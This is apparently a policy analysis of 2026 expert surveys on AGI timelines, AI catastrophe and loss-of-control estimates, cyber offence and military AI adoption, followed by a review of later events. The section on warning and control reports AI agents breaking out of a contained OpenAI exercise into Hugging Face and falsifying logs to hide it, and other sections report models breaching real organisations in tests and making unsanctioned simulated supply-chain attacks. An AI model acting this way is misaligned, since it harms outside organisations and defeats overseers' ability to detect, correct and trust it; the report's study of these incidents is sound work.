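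Of the respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. Nearly half of this group had worked at the Pentagon, and about a third each at the State Department and in the Executive Office of the President. But more respondents listed expertise in technology or technology policy (55 percent) than in defence, command and weapons (35 percent), and 85 percent work on the risks or opportunities of AI in their jobs. The results therefore mainly reflect the views of people who already deal with AI. Officers who had spent their careers in a field such as logistics and had never joined an AI working group were much less likely to be invited.

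In their written answers, respondents very often complained that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." So a random sample of American security officials might well have given later dates for AGI than these respondents did.

### AGI in 2032, superintelligence in 2038

This survey defined an "AGI-like" system as a future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system as one that would significantly surpass humans in all domains. The definitions include no test, price or physical task, so respondents had to decide for themselves what would qualify.

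The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for the move from AGI to ASI was 2038, although twenty people answered that it would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say whether the 2038 median includes those twenty. If it doesn't, the median for the whole group would be later. They put the median gap between AGI and ASI at five years. The two medians are six years apart, but the median of each person's gap need not equal that difference.

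People who expect AI to automate AI research often think superintelligence could follow AGI within months. The typical respondent also expected fast progress, but with a gap of five years. This matters for the argument about decisive advantage, because five years would probably give an armed force time to adopt new software, and would give a rival six months behind a lot of time to respond.

The survey also asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of each event. Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent year earlier than their 50 percent year, and another two gave all three dates in reverse. That is about one respondent in six. The analysts kept the seventeen people's 50 percent years and dropped their 10 and 90 percent years. The medians are probably still a fair summary of what respondents expect, but some plainly found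 it hard to put their uncertainty into numbers.

### Warning signs and loss of control

Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and 39 percent were sceptical. A government that expects a warning can plan now and spend most of the money later, while one that doesn't has to pay for its defences in advance and may never find out whether it needed them. In written comments, respondents also saw no process for turning a warning into a decision, so even a clear sign might achieve little.

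The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and they clustered towards both ends, so few people gave an estimate near the median.

Part of the spread may come from the question's wording. "Outside human control" could describe one AI agent that breaks out of a test for a weekend, or a system that nobody can stop. Other answers suggest that many respondents had something closer to the first in mind. Only 26 percent saw a 10 percent or higher chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. These figures would be hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance of losing control by 2036 if respondents had taken loss of control to mean a global disaster.

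The institute's public account overstates this result. Tkeshelashvili told Mauro that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, so at least half of them thought this less likely than not.

### Checking the 61 percent

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, states that 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in pursuit of American leadership in AI. This claim, the survey's most striking, is based on only half of the sample.

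The figure combines two questions. One asked for the probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The other asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Respondents chose from ranges, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared the two choices for the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

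| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| Same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61 percent are therefore about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. The share for the whole group could be anywhere from 31 percent, if all 55 people without a pair of answers thought the risk acceptable, to 80 percent, if they all put it at or above their limit. Those 55 may also have differed from the people who gave both answers. About a quarter of those asked for a limit said they were too uncertain to give one, and a person who can't name an acceptable level of risk may be unusually worried or may just distrust the exercise.

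The ties are also a problem, because someone who chose the same range for both questions might think the risk is at the bottom of the range and the limit at the top. Only 25 of the 56 respondents, less than half, clearly judged the risk to be above their limit. Yet elsewhere in their report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit.

A more defensible finding is that respondents disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Thirty-five percent set the highest acceptable risk below 1 percent, while 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more. People with such different limits could fully agree about the dangers of an AI system and still give a president opposite advice.

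### What they expect AI to do to war

The top-ranked risk of military AI was that it would speed up operational decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them, and 62 percent of respondents put it in their top three. For example, an air defence network might spot, identify and engage a target in ten seconds, while the officer in charge needs a minute to judge whether the target is hostile. The officer can slow the network down and lose the benefit of its speed, or approve its choices without really checking them. Fully autonomous weapons ranked second, and the erosion of American technological superiority by adversaries' AI ranked third.

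No view of how AI will reshape conflict had a majority. The largest group, 32 percent, was unsure. Another 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected regional conflicts to become more frequent, and 15 percent expected no significant change. But 54 percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 percent thought it would reduce it. Many respondents evidently fear escalation without a settled idea of the wars it might lead to.

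Only 10 percent of respondents wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is the kind of AI the leading companies are trying to build. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, though some attached conditions, such as finding a way to enforce an agreement. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective of the methods they considered for reducing catastrophic risk.

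#### Attackers may gain first

Forty-two people answered an optional section on cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call them mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16 percent of the survey's 111 respondents, about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. Some of the percentages that the institute highlights as the views of "respondents" come only from these 42 people, including the figures on whether operators could regain control of a rogue agent.

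Of the 42 respondents, 24 (57 percent) expected AI to shift the balance in cyberspace towards attackers. Even if the institute had chosen the 42 at random, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, too wide to establish that most cyber specialists agree. Eighty-one percent of the group thought AI would improve every defensive capability on the list. Those who still expected attackers to gain did so because attacks would come faster than defenders could respond, and because AI would let less skilled people carry them out.

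Several respondents added that old weaknesses nobody has fixed are a greater danger than new kinds of attack, especially at small water, power and municipal systems. This is another reason to doubt that a whole country could repair its networks as quickly as China does in RAND's Cyber Surprise game. Until these weaknesses are fixed, attackers could use AI to find them.

These answers give some support to the idea that AI can quickly become a cyber weapon. Ninety-two percent of the group thought existing AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own. But the "attackers" include criminals and small states as well as great powers. If AI makes attacks easier for everyone, the leading state gains a weapon but also becomes more exposed to attack, and it probably has more networks to protect than most of its rivals.

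#### People, data and procurement

The survey's best evidence on adoption speed comes from open-ended questions about what would help or hinder the US military's use of AI. Respondents most often named people, both a workforce that understands what AI can and can't do and technical staff who can judge a supplier's claims. Many named data, which the armed forces keep in separate systems and at different levels of classification. Roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles cited slow purchasing, and many respondents also blamed a culture that punishes failure. These obstacles all occur between a model's release and the point when it changes a fighting unit.

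Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that respondents see data as the binding technical constraint, "more than compute or talent". For this ranking they quote only one respondent, who wrote that success would depend less on talent, compute or doctrine than on how the military organises its data. Others evidently agreed that data was a serious problem, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many ranked it above compute, and they also call people the central constraint. The claim also covers only compute for military use, not for AI research.

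The claim seems to conflict with Joshua Marcuse's warning that the government will be short of computing power, but both could be right at different times. A unit that can't connect its data to a model won't use much computing power, and may discover a shortage only after it has connected its data.

The team used language models to help sort the written answers into themes, then read every answer to check the result. That is a sensible way to handle more than a thousand comments, but terms such as "many" and "several" don't show how common a view was. One respondent expected the military that learns fastest to outperform the others, even with slightly worse AI, which is close to Michael Horowitz's theory of military innovation.

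Many respondents appear to expect both fast AI progress and slow military adoption. Most expected AGI by 2032, and the obstacles to adoption they described could easily last beyond that date.

#### Nuclear weapons

Nearly everyone (96 percent) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the optional nuclear section, which also had 42 respondents, half were concerned about bringing current or near-term AI into nuclear command and control, and 21 percent viewed it positively. Respondents worried most about an AI system giving a false or ambiguous warning, and about officers trusting the warning because they had no time to check it.

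The nuclear panel at Livermore in 2024 was much less worried about AI in command systems. The difference could come from two years of progress in AI or from different participants. The newer answers are closer to the fears of accidental escalation expressed at the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures.

### Who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035?

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, CFR emailed its survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries. The survey took 10 to 12 minutes to complete, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported it. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Of those who gave their background, 28 percent worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent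 in AI or computer science. Eighty-four percent were based in North America, and 41 percent were at least 65 years old.

The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines frontier AI as the leading edge of what is possible at any given moment, so the bar for 2035 will be much higher than today's. Respondents used a slider to show how many actors they expected to be able to build such systems, from 0 (only two or three) to 100 (dozens, each independently).

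Forty-six percent of respondents expected frontier capability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60. An average would have been misleading because it would have fallen in the range that the fewest people chose.

CFR reversed the scale in some of its published results to make the charts easier to read. In the breakdown by age, a score above 50 means concentration, but on the original slider it meant spread. The median of 67 that Brandt and Segal give for people aged 35 to 49 would therefore have been 33 on the slider. Anyone who read these scores using the questionnaire's labels would get the result backwards.

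Answers between the two ends of the slider are also hard to interpret. Brandt and Segal describe the 46 percent as expecting two or three actors at the frontier, but that label applies only to the very end of the slider. Someone who chose 30 might have had six actors in mind. The questionnaire lists one possible future that is difficult to place on the slider at all, in which the United States and China lead and several other states are close behind.

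#### The effect of age

| Age | People | Expect concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32% |

About 46 percent of respondents in these groups combined expected concentration, almost exactly the same share as in the whole sample. Without respondents aged 65 and over, the figure rises to about 57 percent. The narrow majority expecting spread therefore depends on this oldest group, which is a large part of CFR's sample but would be a small part of most groups of working officials or AI researchers.

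Brandt and Segal don't explain the age difference. Older respondents may remember other technologies, such as nuclear weapons and personal computers, that very few had at first. Younger respondents may know more about the cost of training AI. The difference could also reflect occupation, if younger members are more likely to work for technology companies. Comparing respondents with similar technical knowledge would help separate these possibilities, and CFR asked people to rate their own knowledge.

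#### Two explanations for the divide

Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether scaling laws will hold, or may define the spread of frontier AI differently. Scaling laws describe how AI models improve in a regular way as developers add data, computing power and size. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, they develop only the first explanation. One group, they write, expects scaling to keep working, which would keep the frontier expensive and concentrated. The other expects better algorithms, chips or model designs to make frontier AI smaller and cheaper.

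The technical explanation is plausible, but it is a guess because the questionnaire had no question about scaling laws. The second group's reasoning, as Brandt and Segal describe it, also has a gap. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training a model and a newcomer can afford $100 million. If a new method makes training ten times cheaper, the newcomer can build what used to cost $1 billion, but the leader can use the same method to build what used to cost $10 billion. The newcomer would still be behind the frontier CFR asked about, which moves as the leader advances.

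Cheaper methods would spread frontier capability if spending more stopped making models much better, because the leader would then gain little from its extra money. Frontier capability would also spread if more states or firms were willing to pay the full price. Both are possible, but cheaper AI alone would not bring about either.

Confusion over what counts as spread may explain more of the divide than Brandt and Segal suggest in their shorter article. More than 65 percent of respondents thought the release of an open-source model that matched the frontier would spread frontier capability. Such a release would let many people use and adapt a frontier model, but it would not by itself give them the "independent" capacity, in the slider's wording, to develop the next one. Some respondents may have been thinking about who will have powerful AI rather than who will be able to build the best.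 Others may have reasoned that developers would learn enough from the released model to catch up, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Another result doesn't support the technical explanation, although Brandt and Segal's description of it suggests that it does. They write that 64 percent of respondents think the Global South needs a fundamental shift towards less resource-hungry AI if it is to benefit meaningfully. None of the four answers CFR offered mentions such a shift. The closest is that AI becomes "accessible at low cost", which would also describe a cheap subscription to an American model, even if only two companies in the world could build one.

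#### What the divide means for a decisive lead

CFR asked about compute as a limit on who can train frontier models, not as a possible limit on how fast a leading laboratory improves them. Its results therefore help little in judging whether research can speed up without more chips.

They do bear on whether a large lead is likely. If dozens of actors can build frontier AI in 2035, one state would struggle to keep a lead over all the others. But concentration doesn't imply a single leader, because the two or three remaining actors could include one American and one Chinese developer, in which case neither government would have a monopoly. A respondent could therefore expect extreme concentration and still reject the idea of a decisive advantage.

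Fifty-three percent of respondents thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier capability further. Brandt and Segal suggest that both governments would invest more and guard their work more closely. Respondents also thought that putting AI into military systems makes conflict between great powers more likely. The other survey had a similar finding on escalation between the United States and China.

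The time frames of the two surveys are hard to compare. The practitioners' median dates put 2035 three years after AGI and three years before superintelligence, but CFR's questionnaire mentions neither. Some of its respondents may have imagined AI that does most intellectual work, and others a better version of the chatbots they were using in 2026.

### Do security experts still expect AGI later than AI researchers?

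The 111 practitioners gave an earlier date for AGI than respondents did in either of the two large surveys of AI experts, even though security specialists have a reputation for being sceptical about it. Some specialists, such as Sarah Kreps, do expect AGI fairly late.

One of these is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel it describes as more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The other is a series by the research group AI Impacts, which polls people who have published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the numbers from the fourth round, published in September 2026. Fifty-nine leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk answered a third, much smaller survey in February 2026, before a meeting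 on the subject.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | 50 percent date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 US security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 | None stated |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90 percent of roles in the 2025 economy, more cheaply than people | 2033 | It has to be feasible, not in use |
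| AI researchers, 1,580 in the whole survey (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | It has to be feasible, not in use |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | It has to be feasible, not in use |
| AI experts on a panel of over 300 (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of useful tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that this has happened |

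#### A date with a condition attached

The 2050 date in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is conditional. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the year with a 50 percent chance if that happens. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 percent unconditional chance by 2050. Experts gave 2065 as the year with a 75 percent conditional chance, so a straight line between the two points puts the unconditional 50 percent date at about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

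The panel also has to agree, which could happen well after the system exists. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, while more than half thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Such disagreement could delay a majority verdict. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had earlier corrected its account of a similarly designed question after critics objected that forecasting a panel's conclusion is different from forecasting the event itself.

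#### How much the definitions explain

A change of wording can move these dates by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50 percent date was 2042 when the question was about tasks and 2098 when it was about occupations. The gap was even bigger in the previous round, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of participants.

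The practitioners' date is 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's and ten years earlier than the AI Impacts date for tasks. Both gaps are much smaller than the 56-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, so differences in wording could fully explain them, though this doesn't prove that they do.

Differences in definition and timing could quite plausibly explain the whole ten-year gap. The researchers' definition, given in full in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, while the practitioners' definition requires only knowledge and intelligence. The researchers also answered about a year and a half earlier. Their median date moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, and at that pace it would have been around 2036 by the summer of 2026. The pace is uncertain, since the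 median barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but a remaining gap of four years would be small enough for the physical tasks to explain.

The 18-year gap is harder to explain. The two groups answered in the same spring, so the survey dates can't account for it. The definitions may explain much of it, since the institute's is much stricter and its condition adds a further delay. But some real disagreement seems to remain, because the same panel also gave cautious answers to questions that don't depend on any definition of AGI. Its experts put only an 11 percent chance on AI having an impact by 2040 comparable to the rise of humans, and a 24 percent chance on one comparable to agriculture. They thought an impact like that of electricity was most likely. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2038 would probably choose a higher level.

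Some evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts are too cautious. In April and May, its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

#### Similar groups, similar dates

The safety leaders' date of 2033 is almost the same as the practitioners' 2032, but the safety leaders' definition of AGI includes physical jobs. One of them would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone, so on a comparable definition the safety leaders may expect AGI slightly sooner than the practitioners do. The Cybernews poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In that poll, 47 percent of researchers thought AGI already existed or would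 arrive within two years, and 66 percent thought it would arrive within five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, slightly earlier than the practitioners' date.

Selection probably explains some of the similarity. An institute concerned about AI's risks recruited the practitioners mostly from people working on AI whom it already knew or whom its contacts recommended. The safety leaders were going to a meeting about existential risk. AI Impacts has nearly the opposite problem. Only about 10 percent of the researchers it emailed responded, and it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who increasingly don't publish at the conferences it draws on.

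Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of the professional forecasting community, but forecasters agree much less about AGI than this comparison suggests. The paper cites a model from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, and a public forecasting question about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. It doesn't mention the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050, although two of its four authors work there.

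On this evidence, security experts who work on AI no longer expect AGI later than AI researchers as a whole, although they may still expect it slightly later than AI safety specialists. Nobody has shown that this is also true of the wider security community. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this fairly cheaply by giving its detailed definition to its own panel and a broader sample of officials, including some whose jobs don't involve AI.

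## July to December 2026: what events showed about the disputed points

Nearly everyone in the meetings, games and surveys gave their views before mid-July 2026. Over the following months, AI agents broke into real organisations, a British institute tested new models against a well-protected network, auditors examined the Pentagon's AI projects, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. These events bear on several claims that participants could previously only argue about, though they don't show what AGI would do.

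### Software-only advantage: breaking into a hardened network

The best evidence on AI as a cyber weapon comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish it, in April 2026. A newer version did better in May and also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

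Both networks were undefended, and in April AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it.

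| Range | Model | Successful runs | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones (May) | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Automated protection, no security team |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, no security team |

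Mathur reports the run counts for Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. AISI gave the models one instruction, to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research systems, and planted no route for them to find. The models ran experiments to test their theories about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

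OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement on 1 September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cyber in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. OpenAI makes these classifications itself, so AISI's result is useful outside support for that classification.

Michael Horowitz had doubted that attackers could easily break into a well-defended network, partly because of how hard Stuxnet had been. The December result weakens that argument, since the models did some of the research that used to need scarce experts for a few hundred dollars. It also makes it more believable that whoever leads in AI could quickly turn that lead into a weapon, at least in cyberspace.

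#### Why this is not yet an advantage over a state

A router error made it easier for the models to get in than AISI intended. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly. They still had no login details, but they didn't have to break in from outside.

The range had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI investigated suspicious activity or tried to remove the intruder. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a lot of time to notice the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the tests don't show that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies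 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

All 23 successes were also on one small network, Zero Energy. They show that the models can reliably beat that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how many others the models could beat. The results could overstate or understate the models' ability to attack other networks. Zero Energy has no cloud services, which most organisations use, but it also has none of the forgotten old machines that make real networks easier to attack. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live networks.

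After breaking in, an attacker would still have work to do before the attack had any military effect. A state's most important systems may be on isolated networks, and the attacker has to understand the equipment well enough to disable it at the right moment. Jim Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would have to do this to many systems at once. If it had 50 targets and a 90 percent chance of disabling each, and the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the chance of disabling all 50 would be about half of one percent. On average it would disable 45, which could be a national disaster, but the other five might include the systems that the victim needs to retaliate.

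The advantage would also have to last. A defender can use similar models to find its own weaknesses, and Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but many will not manage that. At the survey's launch event, as Mauro reports, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said he was concerned that smaller defenders, such as water and rural power systems, might not get good AI tools even if large companies and the government do.

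AISI ran the test with the safeguards that make the public models refuse cyberattacks switched off, but this caveat matters less for states than for criminals. A government working with the developer could have them switched off for its own hackers, and a government that stole the model might be able to switch them off itself. AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than it observed. The December result is therefore good evidence that a state with access to these models could break into networks that would once have withstood an attack, but it doesn't show that another great power would be unable to resist, recover or strike back.

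### Warning and control: who noticed, and when

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise that was supposed to be contained, then falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, which investigated for OpenAI's August disclosure, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored. No government had ordered the attack, and nobody at OpenAI had intended it.

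The dates are in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of the investigations:

- **11 to 13 July:** the agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their reports.

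OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and the attack was public knowledge for four of those days. The public waited more than six weeks for a detailed explanation. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players wait a week to learn that AI agents were to blame, which now looks realistic or even slightly optimistic.

Other cases took longer to come out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case had gone undisclosed for at least three months. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also links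 to a news report about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing, and to an incident in AISI's own cyber testing.

Whether these incidents were a loss of control depends on how readily the people responsible could have stopped them. OpenAI could act once it knew that agents had escaped, but a developer can't stop an escape it hasn't detected. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of poor detection than of AI that resists every attempt to shut it down.

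#### Would independent government testing have helped?

Players in RAND's games, officials in the European exercises and the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed all wanted governments to be able to assess AI for themselves. In the survey's foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that respondents agreed the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to do this. In a November report on RAND's economic games, Sytsma also calls for governments to evaluate AI independently instead of relying on what laboratories report about themselves. The report adds evidence from more players, but RAND organised these games too.

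The July attack supports the demand, since the victim was the first to report it publicly and the developer explained it. But a government team that only examined models before release might have missed the attack, because it happened during a developer's own testing. Catching such an attack would require monitoring inside the company or requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

Britain already has a government tester, AISI, whose record is encouraging but mixed. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI used simulated cyber evaluations to test whether it would attack targets it had not been told to attack. Another AI model simulated the environment, so no real systems were at risk, and AISI switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks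 in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Players had said they lacked this kind of information. It reached the public on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI started rolling out the model. A government that wants test results to affect a release needs them earlier, and it also needs either the power to delay the release or a developer willing to wait. AISI's own incident shows that government testers can also lose track of an agent, so having the state do the testing would not remove the risk.

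### Spread: a lead of months

One rough measure of how quickly followers catch up is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this lag at about four months. AISI puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

If this continues, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027, since OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. No company would enforce safeguards on its use. Criminals and small states would benefit as well as great powers, so defenders have until then to prepare.

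In the earlier example, a state with a six-month lead had five months to use a cyber tool that took one month to field. With a four-month lead it would have three months, and with a seven-month lead it would have six. These figures are much closer to the Livermore panellists' view that followers would soon catch up than to the idea of permanent dominance.

The gap in ability can still grow even if the lag in months stays the same. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress sped up until the length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4 to 11 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat AISI's earlier trend, though AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new one. A short lag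 is therefore reassuring only as long as automated AI research hasn't made models improve much more each month.

The open-weight lag also only approximates the lead that matters to a government. It is counted from public release, so it leaves out any time a laboratory spends using a model privately, and a state with early access could add that time to its lead. But a rival's best closed model may be ahead of anything people can download, which would make the lead smaller than the lag.

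Followers may also be close partly because they are copying. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, June 2026) argued that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can learn from the public frontier models those systems are built on. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but is much less useful for overtaking it, and it becomes harder if the leader keeps its best models private. If copying explains most of the short lag, a government could lengthen its lead through secrecy, but others would then find its progress harder to judge.

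Chips seem to spread more slowly than models. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution. But if he is roughly right, China could have a model as good as the best American one from a few months earlier and still be unable to run nearly as many copies of it for research or military work as the United States could.

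### Adoption speed: orders and systems in use

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 are both orders, so neither is evidence that a unit fights differently. The strategy aims to make the department an "AI first" fighting force. It sets new timelines, directs officials to measure how new AI affects missions, and favours models free from company rules that might limit lawful military uses. A dispute over such rules had already kept Anthropic off the classified networks. If the Pentagon publishes the mission measurements, they could eventually be much better evidence of adoption than a count of users.

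For now, the best independent evidence is *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. It describes how the department develops, uses and oversees AI.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 strategy | Leaders have ordered faster adoption | Whether units have carried out the order |
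| 378 AI use cases reported by February 2026 | Many parts of the department are working on AI | How many are in regular service |
| GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users | Staff can get and try commercial models | Whether combat units work differently |
| Maven, a project that finds objects in images and video | Military commands use AI to search for targets and unusual activity | How much it changes the result of a fight |

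Maven is the clearest case of a working system on this list. The Pentagon started it in 2017, well before the current generation of models, so it shows that adoption happens but is little evidence of how fast an army could absorb a model released this year.

GAO also questioned officials about ten AI projects, including some for recognising targets and processing surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said the project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 378 are too few to represent the rest.

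The office responsible for helping with these problems was understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to let parts of the military share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, and expected to leave the vacancies open during a reorganisation.

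This fits the survey respondents' complaint that people and organisation hold back military AI more than models do. But an unfinished safety plan doesn't necessarily mean slow adoption, because a department could field AI faster by checking it less. The audit doesn't measure how many projects moved from development into units or how long they took. Auditors could settle much of this by following a sample of projects from approval to regular use and recording where each one stalled.

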